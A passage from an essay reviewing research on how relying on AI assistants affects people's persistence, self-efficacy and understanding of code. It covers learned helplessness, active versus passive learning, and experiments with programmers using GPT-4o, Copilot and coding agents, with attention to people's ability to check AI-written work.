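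Practice could explain part of the fraction results. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems adding, multiplying and dividing fractions, while many GPT-5 users had not. The first test problem was identical to one of the earlier problems, so a control participant might have worked it out by hand minutes before, while a GPT-5 user might only have copied the answer. On this view, GPT-5 users had less practice, but using the AI didn't damage their ability. Practice is a less obvious explanation for the reading results because the reading test used new texts, although its questions followed a similar pattern.

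Participants in all three experiments also knew that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right, so they could skip a tedious fraction problem and finish sooner without losing pay. Their skipping therefore does not show that people stop trying when the result matters to them. It may have been a sensible decision, and an overseer who is paid the same whether or not they find errors may make it too.

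In the second experiment, the people who asked GPT-5 directly for answers did worse on the test than everyone else, including those who asked for hints. They also did worse than they had on the pretest. But participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the lower scores. The groups had similar pretest scores, which suggests similar ability, but people who wanted to finish quickly might have both asked for answers and skipped problems later. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to an AI that gives only hints.

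Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts an hour. In Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, Liu said the concern is losing the productive struggle that builds skill over time, but a session this short can't show a loss that takes months. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?*, came to a similar conclusion about the headlines on the experiments and saw little reason to worry about occasional use.

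Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered students' final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and their activity on the course website by 0.90. Some students may have been less active because they used the tutor instead of the usual materials, not because they gave up. The lower grades suggest that this switch left students worse off, but they are little evidence of why students made it.

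None of this meets the conditions for learned helplessness. The people with GPT-5 had a great deal of control, since they got an answer whenever they asked for one, and they didn't have to endure anything they couldn't change. But like the yoked dogs, some of them later gave up on something they could probably have done.

### Why people skipped the problems

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. When an AI finishes a task in seconds, it may change people's sense of how long the task should take, so that doing it alone feels harder than before. Each use of the AI then makes the next one more attractive. People who never struggle with a problem alone may also not find out what they are capable of.

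A helpless person believes that trying won't work. Someone with a shifted sense of time may believe that it would work but take too long, and someone who lacks self-knowledge doesn't know whether it would. Paying for correct answers should therefore get someone who finds the work slow to try again, but it should do little for someone who is sure of failing. One or two successes should be enough to show someone who lacks self-knowledge that trying can work, but they were not enough for many of the helpless dogs.

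flyingpenguin's *Skinner’s AI* proposes another explanation, that the drop is simply what happens when a reliable reward suddenly stops. The post compares the experiment to conditioning, in which an animal learns to expect a reward and then no longer gets it. This seems plausible for the skipping. It also implies that the effect should fade as people get used to working alone, and three test problems are too few to show whether it does.

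People can also overestimate what they know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined, so they attempted too much rather than giving up. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people with the AI followed it less and declined more often, but still far less often than people without it.

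Liu and colleagues can't say which explanation is right, partly because they report no measure of people's confidence in their own ability (self-efficacy) in the paper or its appendices. An online rerun of the fraction experiment, *Persistence Study Results*, adds questions about confidence, counts skipped problems separately from wrong answers and offers optional bonus problems to see who keeps going. Its organiser calls it a demonstration, "not a serious replication", and expects volunteers to be unusually motivated. Those additions would still be useful in a serious replication.

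### The missing experiment

These experiments compare people who used an AI with people who did not, or people who used it in different ways. They do not compare people who go through the same events, some with control over them and some without, which is the comparison that made the dog experiments convincing. No published experiment appears to make this comparison with AI and then test how well people check its work.

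In one possible experiment, three groups produce a short report from a set of documents. The directing group asks an AI for changes, and the AI makes them. Each person in the yoked group is paired with someone in the directing group and sees the same drafts at the same moments. The yoked people also type requests, but only their partners' requests change the drafts. The third group writes the report without AI. Everyone then checks a new report for planted errors, and can consult the source documents and correct what they find. The researchers record who opens the sources, who notices each error and who corrects it.

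If the yoked people have learned that their actions are useless, they should look less or let more errors go than the directing group. The directing group should do about as well as the people who wrote without AI. If the problem is a lack of practice, both AI groups should perform similarly, and worse than the people who wrote without AI.

People who direct an AI have to think about what they want, so they might learn more about the task than their yoked partners and spot more errors for that reason alone. To help separate these explanations, a fourth group could watch the same drafts without making any requests, like the students who only listened to the noise. If the watchers check as well as the directing group and only the yoked people do worse, the experience of trying and failing causes the decline. If the watchers do as badly as the yoked people, not being involved is enough to cause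 it.

The yoked people would need to find out that their requests have no effect, which Honeycutt and colleagues' participants mostly did not. The drafts would also need faults that people want to remove, because with excellent drafts the experiment would test the effect of unearned success instead. In the final check, the researchers should pay people for each error they find and deduct money for false alarms, so that people who skip the check earn less. They should also test some people a day later, as Seligman and Maier did with their dogs, and ask everyone beforehand how well they expect to do.

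They would also have to check that the directing group felt in control. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), people pressed a key that produced a beep and led a computer to carry out a movement, then estimated the time between events. People tend to perceive the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they feel they caused the result, and the estimates suggested that participants felt responsible for the beep but not for the final movement. Someone who directs an AI successfully may similarly feel that the AI did it all, and may then behave much like a yoked participant.

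## Passive teaching, active learning and confidence

Someone who feels that an AI did all the work has learned nothing about what they could have done themselves. According to the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy, this is a serious loss because confidence comes mainly from a person's own successes. The claim that building things restores confidence relies on the same idea. Most of the evidence comes from university science courses, where lectures stand in for passive use of AI. The comparison is loose because students at a lecture are not handing work over to anyone, but some of these studies measured both confidence and ability.

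### Where confidence comes from

*Understanding Self-Efficacy in the Context of Software Engineering* (Ribeiro, Lima and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bandura's four sources of self-efficacy apply to programmers. The most effective is a mastery experience, which means succeeding at a task. People also gain confidence when they watch someone like themselves succeed, and when others tell them they are capable. The fourth source is their physical and emotional state, because a person who feels anxious about a task may conclude that they can't do it.

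Success at an easy task does little for self-efficacy. According to Bandura, the task must be difficult but possible, and the person has to work through obstacles. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they are good at finding bugs. Good bug-finders spot an obvious bug 99 percent of the time and poor ones 90 percent, so finding it should raise the programmer's estimate only to 52 percent. If good bug-finders spot a subtle bug 70 percent of the time and poor ones 10 percent, finding that one should raise the estimate to 88 percent. Missing the obvious bug, however, should lower the estimate more than missing the subtle one, to 9 percent rather than 25 percent.

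If an AI agent finds the bug, good and poor programmers get the same result, so neither learns anything about their own ability. Passive use would therefore remove evidence that people could base their confidence on, without necessarily making them less confident. They may then judge themselves by other things, such as how good the AI looks or how easy the work felt. That could be why the AI experiments disagree. In Lee and colleagues' study, the professionals who copied an AI's answers lost self-efficacy, but in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, wrong advice from an AI made people more confident, though in their answers rather than their abilities.

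People with low self-efficacy tend to avoid difficult tasks or put less effort into them, which can look like helplessness. High self-efficacy also has risks. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study by Moores and Chang in which overconfident software engineering students performed worse. Among students who received feedback on their performance, those with higher self-efficacy did better.

### Exam results

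The evidence that active learning improves knowledge is much stronger than the evidence about confidence. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies of undergraduate courses. In the lecture classes, the teacher talked continuously while students took notes and occasionally asked a question. Some active classes spent only 10 to 15 percent of the time on questions that students answered with handheld clickers, while others had no lectures.

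Across 158 studies, students in active classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests than students in lectures. That difference would move a student from the middle of a lecture class to its 68th percentile. In the 67 studies that reported failure rates, 21.8 percent of students failed under active learning and 33.8 percent under lectures. These rates usually count D grades and withdrawals as failures.

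Few of these studies were proper experiments. Only 16 of the exam comparisons assigned students at random or had the same students try both methods. Their average effect was similar, though, at 0.51. None of the failure-rate studies used random assignment. The teachers had also volunteered to use active learning, so reluctant teachers might not achieve as much. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, complain that many studies compare one year's students with the previous year's, or lose far more students from one group than from the other.

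It is also unclear what worked. *Use of a specific set of learner-centered evidence-based teaching practices* notes that many of the studies behind the best-known meta-analyses barely describe what the active classes did. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures*, a meta-analysis of one well-defined method, found a smaller gain in achievement than Freeman and colleagues did (0.29 standard deviations), but almost the same difference in failure rates.

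### Confidence in lecture courses and active courses

Unlike Freeman and colleagues, Ballen, Wieman and colleagues (2017) measured self-efficacy in *Enhancing Diversity in Undergraduate Science*. They studied an evolutionary biology course at Cornell University that changed from lectures in 2014 to active learning in 2015. In the active year, students prepared before class, took short quizzes and solved problems in groups. Students in both years rated their confidence in six scientific tasks from 1 to 5 at the start and end of the course.

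Confidence rose more in the active year, but it also rose on most tasks in the lecture year. On the five general tasks, such as interpreting graphs, lecture students gained between 0.10 and 0.49 points on average, according to Ballen and colleagues' supplementary material. They gained slightly more than the active students in judging whether scientific evidence is valid (0.49 against 0.41), which is probably the task closest to oversight. Only their confidence in understanding the course itself fell, by 0.18 points, which could be due to chance given how widely the answers varied. In the active year, that confidence rose by 0.75 points.

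These results provide little evidence that passive teaching lowers self-efficacy. They support the idea that active teaching raises it somewhat more than passive teaching does, although each year had different students and many did not complete both surveys.

Confidence and performance did not always rise together. Students from ethnic groups under-represented in science improved their grades and their scores on an ungraded test, and caught up with their classmates. The classmates gained just as much confidence, but their results didn't improve. Among the under-represented students, those who gained the most confidence also tended to learn the most, and Ballen and colleagues concluded that confidence drove the improvement. But they measured both changes over the same semester, and the students could equally have become more confident because they were learning more.

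Students may gain confidence mainly in the skills they practise. *Field courses narrow demographic achievement gaps in ecology and evolutionary biology* reports that students on a field course became more confident about identifying species, designing experiments and giving talks, while those in a lecture course showed no significant gains. A lecture course offers little practice in these skills, and students who sign up for fieldwork may differ from those who don't.

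Random assignment deals with that second problem. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned statistics tutorial groups to one of two workshops. Some groups took part in a computer-based experiment and analysed their own data, while the others only heard about the experiment and analysed ready-made data. Taking part was associated with greater knowledge and confidence, but only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

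The physics results are less encouraging. In *Understanding the development of interest and self-efficacy in active-learning undergraduate physics courses*, Dou, Brewe and colleagues (2018) followed 221 students in courses that were largely group work and discussion. By the end, their self-efficacy in physics had fallen by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers had no lecture group for comparison, but they cite earlier research in which students taught this way passed more often than lecture students and lost less confidence, so introductory physics may lower confidence however it is taught.

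One explanation they offer is that students arrive with unrealistic expectations and correct them as they discover how hard physics is. If so, their confidence fell because it became more accurate. *The influence of active learning practices on student anxiety* suggests that active classes can also make students anxious by creating more occasions for failure. Anxiety is one of Bandura's four sources of self-efficacy, so an active class could lower a student's confidence without making it more accurate.

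Better practice doesn't always raise confidence. In *Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice*, Cen, Aleven and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 54 ninth-graders who practised one topic on paper and another with a computer tutor that gave hints and feedback on each step. The students learned about half a standard deviation more with the tutor, but the tutor had no significant effect on their self-efficacy. Two 40-minute sessions may have been too short to change it. Students solved problems in both conditions, so the study mainly tested the feedback and hints.

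### Learning more and feeling it less

Students can misjudge how much they have learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly split the students in an introductory physics course into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group attended a polished lecture while the other worked actively on the same material with the same handouts. The groups swapped for the second class. Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less.

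Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. A good lecture is easy to follow, and people can mistake that ease for understanding. In interviews described in The Hechinger Report, students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

In TheScienceBreaker, the researchers advise teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. This helps if the students are learning, but people also struggle when they are lost. The mismatch may fade with experience, since Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall course evaluations rose when Harvard courses switched to active learning. But it doesn't fade everywhere. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* surveyed students about entire courses. In classes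 with a lot of group activity, 67.5 percent felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little.

Boedeker and colleagues found the opposite in a similar experiment with 146 medical students. Each student learned about high blood pressure and reading electrocardiograms, one in a lecture and the other in an active session, assigned at random. In the active sessions, teams discussed each question for a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the active session, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. Almost all of the gain in test scores came from students with below-average first-year grades.

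The medical students had already done team-based learning in their first year, so the effort may have felt more normal to them. They also heard the right answer within minutes, whereas the physics students feared that their errors would go uncorrected. Neither experiment tested these explanations. Active learning therefore seems to make people more competent, though it can make them feel either more or less so.

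In Boedeker and colleagues' survey, "feeling of learning" combined how much students felt they had learned with how much they enjoyed the session, how effective they found the instructor and whether they wanted more teaching of the same kind. This is not quite the same as self-efficacy, because a student could enjoy a lecture and still doubt that they could solve the problems alone.

### How watching creates false confidence

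Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, asked more directly what people think they can do. In six experiments with 2,225 participants, some people watched a video of a skilled performance once and others watched it about 20 times without practising. In three of them, the researchers compared people's predictions of their own performance with how they actually did.

| Task | Predicted score after 1 / 20 viewings | Actual score after 1 / 20 viewings |
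|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 34 / 44 | 27 / 21 |
| Doing the moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 / 4.5 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (0 to 100 percent) | 56 / 68 | 48 / 49 |

Extra viewings raised predictions in all three tasks but didn't significantly change actual performance. The dart throwers were different people from those who made the predictions, but in the other two tasks the same people made the predictions and performed the task.

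Another experiment used a video of someone pulling a tablecloth out from under dishes. When the researchers cropped the video to show the dishes but not the performer, repeated watching no longer made people feel that they had significantly improved. People seem to become confident because they can follow each step, and then underestimate how hard the steps are to carry out.

In the last experiment, museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins 20 times and rated how much they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling them, and this brief contact corrected their confidence, lowering their average rating from 3.06 to 2.23 out of 7. Writing an explanation of how the juggler did it, or reading the pins' weight and dimensions, made no significant difference.

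Kardas and O'Brien studied physical skills, where much depends on how a movement feels, so their findings may not apply to programmers who watch an AI agent write code. The effect might be weaker for code review, which is mostly reading, because people who spent a minute reading instructions for the tablecloth trick were not significantly more confident than people who spent five seconds. Even people who watched the trick repeatedly were only modestly confident, at 3.91 out of 7, so they did not think they had become experts.

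The experiments show that passivity can raise confidence, whereas learned helplessness would lower it. Someone with low confidence may not attempt a check that they would have done well, while someone with false confidence may skip it because it seems unnecessary, or do it badly and trust the result. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants were usually confident even when an error remained, which looks much more like false confidence.

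The remedies also differ. A person with low confidence needs to succeed at something hard, while a person with false confidence needs to find out what they missed. Encouragement might help the first but would probably make the second worse. An employer who measures only self-efficacy can't tell which problem a programmer has, because the score doesn't show whether the confidence is justified. The employer would have to ask programmers how many errors they expect to find and compare that with the number they actually find.

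### Why producing an answer helps

In 1978, the psychologists Slamecka and Graf gave people pairs of related words. Some people read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to think of a word with the same meaning. People later remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had only read. Bertsch and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of this "generation effect" in a 2007 meta-analysis and estimated its average size at 0.40 standard deviations.

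To produce "fast", a person has to search their memory for words related to "rapid", which probably strengthens the link between the two words and makes "fast" easier to recall. The benefit largely disappears with meaningless strings of letters, where there is nothing to search for. This suggests that people need some relevant knowledge before generation can help them, which a complete beginner may lack.

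According to *Guiding learners to predict the benefits of retrieval*, most students who test themselves do so to find out what they know, and are largely unaware that recalling an answer also strengthens their memory of it. A programmer might similarly see writing code by hand only as a way to produce code, and overlook what they learn by doing it.

The benefit may also be narrow. In an online anatomy course described in *Do active learning techniques promote higher academic performance*, active learning generally made no difference to exam results, but students scored higher on the topics they had taught to others. By the same logic, writing one part of a program by hand may do little for a programmer's knowledge of the rest.

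In 2014, the educational psychologists Chi and Wylie proposed a more detailed ranking with four levels of engagement. They predict that people learn more at each level than at the one before. The programming examples are not theirs.

| Engagement | What the learner does | Example with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes in information | Reads the code |
| Active | Handles the material without adding to it | Copies or highlights lines |
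| Constructive | Produces something that the material did not contain | Predicts the output, or explains why a line is needed |
| Interactive | Builds on a partner's ideas while the partner does the same | Works out a fix with a colleague |

Copying code counts as active in this ranking, although a person who only copies an AI's code is still using the AI passively. Producing something new matters more than being physically active. An overseer who writes down what a program should output before running it is doing constructive work, even if they wrote none of the program. However, Chi and Wylie classify people mainly by visible behaviour, which can mislead. A silent reader may be explaining every line to themselves, and two colleagues may talk without adding to each other's ideas.

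### How much guidance beginners need

In 2006, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark published a well-known critique of teaching that leaves students to discover things for themselves. They argued that people can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once. Experts cope because they recognise familiar patterns and recall what to do. Beginners don't have these patterns, so they search for a solution by trial and error. The search uses up the attention they need for learning, and they can solve the problem without remembering how they did it.

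Their main evidence was research on worked examples, which show every step of a solution. In Sweller and Cooper's 1985 experiments, algebra students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practiced by solving problems themselves. The advantage did not extend to problems with a different structure. It also shrinks as people gain experience and can eventually reverse, because experts waste effort when they have to follow steps they already know.

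Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in 2007 that Kirschner and colleagues had attacked something few teachers do. They argued that good problem-based courses give students a lot of help, including hints, structured tasks and short explanations when they need them. Kirschner and colleagues answered that if guidance makes these courses work, teachers should give all of it from the start.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Alfieri and colleagues supports part of each position. Students who had to discover things without help learned 0.38 standard deviations less than students who received explicit teaching. When teachers supported discovery with feedback, worked examples or requests for explanations, students did 0.30 standard deviations better than with other kinds of teaching. Most of the successful active classes described above supported discovery in this way, since a teacher chose the problems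 and usually explained the answers.

The objection has little force for the programmer with ten years of experience, because experienced people tend to gain more from solving problems than from studying solutions. It is more serious for the graduate who has never programmed without an agent. Telling that graduate to build everything by hand could leave them stuck, and repeated failure is unlikely to build self-efficacy. They would probably do better to study a few solutions closely, then complete partly finished programs, then write their own.

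### Helplessness and building in mathematics and programming

In 1975, the psychologist Carol Dweck tested a treatment for helplessness in mathematics. She worked with 12 children, aged 8 to 13, whose performance collapsed when they failed a problem. For 25 sessions, half of the children received only problems they could solve. The other half sometimes failed, and Dweck's team told them they needed to try harder. Afterwards, the children who had only succeeded still did badly after a failure, while the others maintained or improved their performance.

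The experiment was tiny, but its result is consistent with Bandura's point that easy success builds little confidence. It also fits Abramson and colleagues' theory, because lack of effort is a temporary cause of failure that a child can change. Telling someone to try harder would be poor advice, though, if their effort really made no difference.

In 1986, Perkins and colleagues observed that some school students learning to program, whom they called "stoppers", gave up as soon as a program went wrong. "Movers" kept trying, although some made haphazard changes without working out what the program was doing. The study had no yoked group, so it can't show that the stoppers had learned helplessness. But writing their own programs was not enough to keep these students from giving up.

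The mathematician Seymour Papert had much higher hopes for programming. He helped create Logo, a language in which children write commands to steer a "turtle" that draws shapes. In *Mindstorms* (1980), he argued that children learn especially well when they build things they care about. Programs rarely work the first time, so he expected children to stop seeing mistakes as proof that they were stupid and start seeing them as something to find and fix. His view is very close to the hopeful part of the claim.

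Early tests of Logo disappointed Papert's supporters. In 1984, Pea and Kurland found that children who had spent a year programming in Logo were no better at planning classroom chores than children who had not. Papert objected that asking what Logo does to children is like asking whether wood produces good houses, since the result depends on how people use it. His objection is fair, but it also means that building things does not guarantee learning.

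Klahr and Carver got a better result in 1988 by explicitly teaching children how to debug. The children learned to compare what a program did with what it should have done, describe the difference, work out which part of the program could have caused it, and check that part first. They became better at fixing Logo programs and at finding mistakes in written directions unrelated to computers, such as those for following a route on a map.

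## Understanding work that an AI wrote

The children Klahr and Carver taught practised on faulty programs. A programmer whose AI agent writes working code meets far fewer faults and may never have to work out why a line is there. They can still read the code, so it isn't obvious that they learn less than someone who wrote it. Researchers have mostly tested this with quizzes, which measure what people know about the code but not whether they would notice an error in it.

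### Learning a new library with an AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them professional or freelance developers, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as counting seconds while other functions run, and it relies on concepts that many Python programmers never need. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

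In two pilot studies, 25 to 35 percent of the comparison group used AI when they were supposed to work without it, so Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on finding errors, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts. The AI users scored 4.15 points lower on average than the people without AI, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They got roughly half of the points, compared with about two thirds for the other group. The AI users were not significantly faster, although all 26 of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

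The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read a similar amount of code, but the people without AI ran into more errors. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Fixing a mistyped variable name teaches a programmer very little, but other errors are hard to fix without learning how the library works. For example, beginners often call a function and pass Trio the result, when Trio needs the function itself. Python then reports an error, and a programmer who fixes it alone has to find out how Trio starts and runs functions, which is the kind of knowledge the quiz tested.

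This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to AI, but not the errors people encountered, and the people without AI also spent more time actively writing code. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison between types of question in advance. A future experiment could test the explanation by giving AI users code with a few Trio errors and making some of those users fix the errors without AI.

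The AI users seem to have known that they had learned less, unlike the people who became falsely confident after watching someone throw darts 20 times. They rated their own learning lower than the comparison group did, and some wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the details. Their learning less wasn't helplessness, because they had little reason to learn Trio thoroughly. Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, and nobody's job depended on knowing Trio.

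### Six ways to use the same assistant

Average scores hide large differences between the AI users. Shen and Tamkin watched their screen recordings and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| What the AI users did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
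| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69 percent, close to the score of people without AI. So AI users who used the assistant to understand the code could learn about as much as people who worked without it.

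The people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code had the lowest scores and took the longest. They were active, sending between 5 and 15 requests each, but they handed over the part of the work that most resembles oversight. The two people with the highest scores had let the AI write the code, so writing code by hand may matter less than working out why it is right. Shen and Tamkin also found no notable difference in scores between people who pasted the AI's code and people who typed it out, which fits Chi and Wylie's ranking of copying below explaining.

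These groups are tiny. If a third person had followed the highest-scoring pattern and got 40 percent on the quiz, its average would have fallen from 86 to 71 percent. People also chose how to use the assistant, and a curious or experienced programmer might both ask for explanations and do well on a quiz.

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested whether explaining code causes people to understand it. The 78 participants were novices, students or recent graduates of coding bootcamps, who built a program with React, a framework for web pages that they had not used professionally. One group used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without restrictions. A second group used the same model, but before the editor accepted any substantial piece of AI-written code, they had to explain in their own words why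 it worked. Another AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions and had to try again. A third group wrote their code by hand.

The two AI groups produced equally good programs, and both did better than the people who worked by hand. Everyone then had 30 minutes to do maintenance work without AI. In the unrestricted group, 77 percent failed, compared with 39 percent of the group that had to explain the code.

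This is stronger evidence than the six patterns, because people did not choose their group. It also tests whether people can work on a program themselves, which is closer to oversight than a quiz is. It doesn't show that explaining the code is what helped, since the guiding questions and the extra time with the code may have helped too. More than a third of the people who had explained their code still could not maintain it.

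### What people know about their own programs

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learned a library. A programmer also needs to know the program they are responsible for, and an expert in Python could still have no idea what their agent wrote yesterday. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols placed per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program or adapt the snippets themselves. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Balepur and colleagues gave the second group a chatbot rather than no AI partly because students who are told to avoid AI often use it anyway.

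The agent users finished faster, and their games met more of the requirements. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to see it, except for any lines included in a question. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 0.59 | 0.96 |
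| What is this piece of code for? | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. The largest is in the second row, where guessing would give 0.50, so the agent users could barely recognise their own programs. But this is mostly a test of memory, and a good reviewer can find a mistake in code they have never seen before. The third row matters more, because it is hard to judge whether code works without knowing what it is supposed to do.

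The questions in the last row seem closest to checking an AI's work, because many bugs amount to a small change in correct code, and an overseer has to work out the consequences. The two groups did equally well on these questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions were too easy or that the agent users still understood how the website behaved. The first explanation is not very convincing, since the chatbot users did worse on these questions than on any of the others. But each student answered only about three of them, so the results are inconclusive.

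The agent users also had more to remember. Their main program files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, partly because their games did more. Balepur and colleagues checked whether the chatbot users were asked easier questions because their programs were less complete, and found little sign of this.

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games by letting players win by occupying all four corners, colouring the symbols and adding a reset button. Both groups had only the chatbot for this task, and they did about equally well despite their different quiz results. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancel out: the agent users started with a more complete game, which made it easier to extend, but they understood it less well, which made it harder. On a scale from 0 to 1, their statistical model estimates that the better starting code raised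 the agent users' scores by 0.18 and that their poorer understanding lowered them by 0.20. The model adjusts for the students' scores on an earlier test of web programming, but it can't rule out other differences between students who understood their code and students who didn't.

Most students still preferred the agent. Even those who had only used the chatbot for the first task rated their preference for using an agent in future at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. The students' ratings of their own understanding matched their quiz results fairly well, so the agent users were not simply overestimating their understanding. One student wondered why they should learn all this if the AI could build it. This student seems to have thought that effort was unnecessary, which is different from helplessness.

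Some agent users reviewed the changes more carefully than others. The seven who at some point accepted changes one file at a time averaged 0.78 on the quiz, while the six who let changes through by sending the next request averaged 0.62. Reviewing may not be the reason for this difference, because the careful reviewers also had somewhat more background knowledge. Even their average was below that of the chatbot users, which was about 0.84.

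With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted games as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but understood their own games less well. With the chatbot, the stronger students also produced better games. A manager who looks only at finished work would therefore find it harder to tell which users can check their work when they use the agent than when they use the chatbot.

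Another question is whether this gap in understanding grows as people forget. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 computing students who solved three problems in the programming language C, either with ChatGPT-4.5 or with a web search that excluded AI. The ChatGPT users scored 89 percent on the problems and the others 69 percent. On a recall test straight afterwards, the ChatGPT users scored 41 percent and the others 53 percent. Two days later, the scores were 39 and 52 percent.

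The ChatGPT users had therefore taken in less than the others to begin with, as the generation effect would predict, but did not forget significantly faster. When asked two days later to write down any line of their own code, 41 percent of them could not recall even part of one, compared with 4 percent of the others. The ChatGPT users also felt that less than half of the code was theirs.

The ChatGPT users spent an average of 16 minutes on the problems, while the others spent 24. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust for this because saving time is one of ChatGPT's effects. That makes sense for measuring what happens when students use ChatGPT, but it leaves open whether the ChatGPT users would have caught up if they had spent the eight minutes they saved studying the code.

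### Studies that found no loss

People made something new in each of these experiments, but programmers often change code that somebody else wrote, and the results for that kind of work look different. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an existing sports website with 3,818 lines of code. They added one without AI and the other with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they completed the first part of the task in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48 percent on understanding the website's code with Copilot and 52 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also did about equally well on questions about bugs.

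Every student worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the website when they started using Copilot, which could have hidden a loss of understanding. The experiment was also too small to detect a moderate loss. But the result may have a simpler explanation. Each feature needed only 70 or 80 lines of new code, so the students had written very little of the code the questions covered, with or without Copilot. If people understand code better because they wrote it, someone working on a colleague's program has little of that advantage to lose by using an AI.

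The Copilot users who understood the code better looked back about 11 times at code after writing it, compared with about twice for the rest. They also spent twice as much of their time writing code. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this repeated checking helped them understand. It could equally be that students who understood the code knew what to check.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI had almost no effect on comprehension. Twenty students each read six short Java programs, three of them with Google's Gemini available to answer questions. They then took a quiz without Gemini, though they could still see the code. They averaged 3.22 out of 4 on the programs they had read with Gemini and 3.23 on the others. However, students got full marks on about half of the programs, so the quiz had little room to show a benefit, and it might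 have missed some kinds of harm too.

In this experiment, Gemini only helped people read programs and did not write any of them, and everyone had to spend a minimum amount of time on the code. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that people learn less when an AI writes the code for them, but it suggests that having an AI available is not harmful in itself. The students also wore a small motor that vibrated every few seconds, and they pressed a button each time it did. They responded 11 percent more slowly with Gemini, which suggests that they were using more mental effort, although they did not rate the work as any harder. About a quarter of them relied on Gemini's explanations instead of reading the code, which would be risky if an explanation were wrong.

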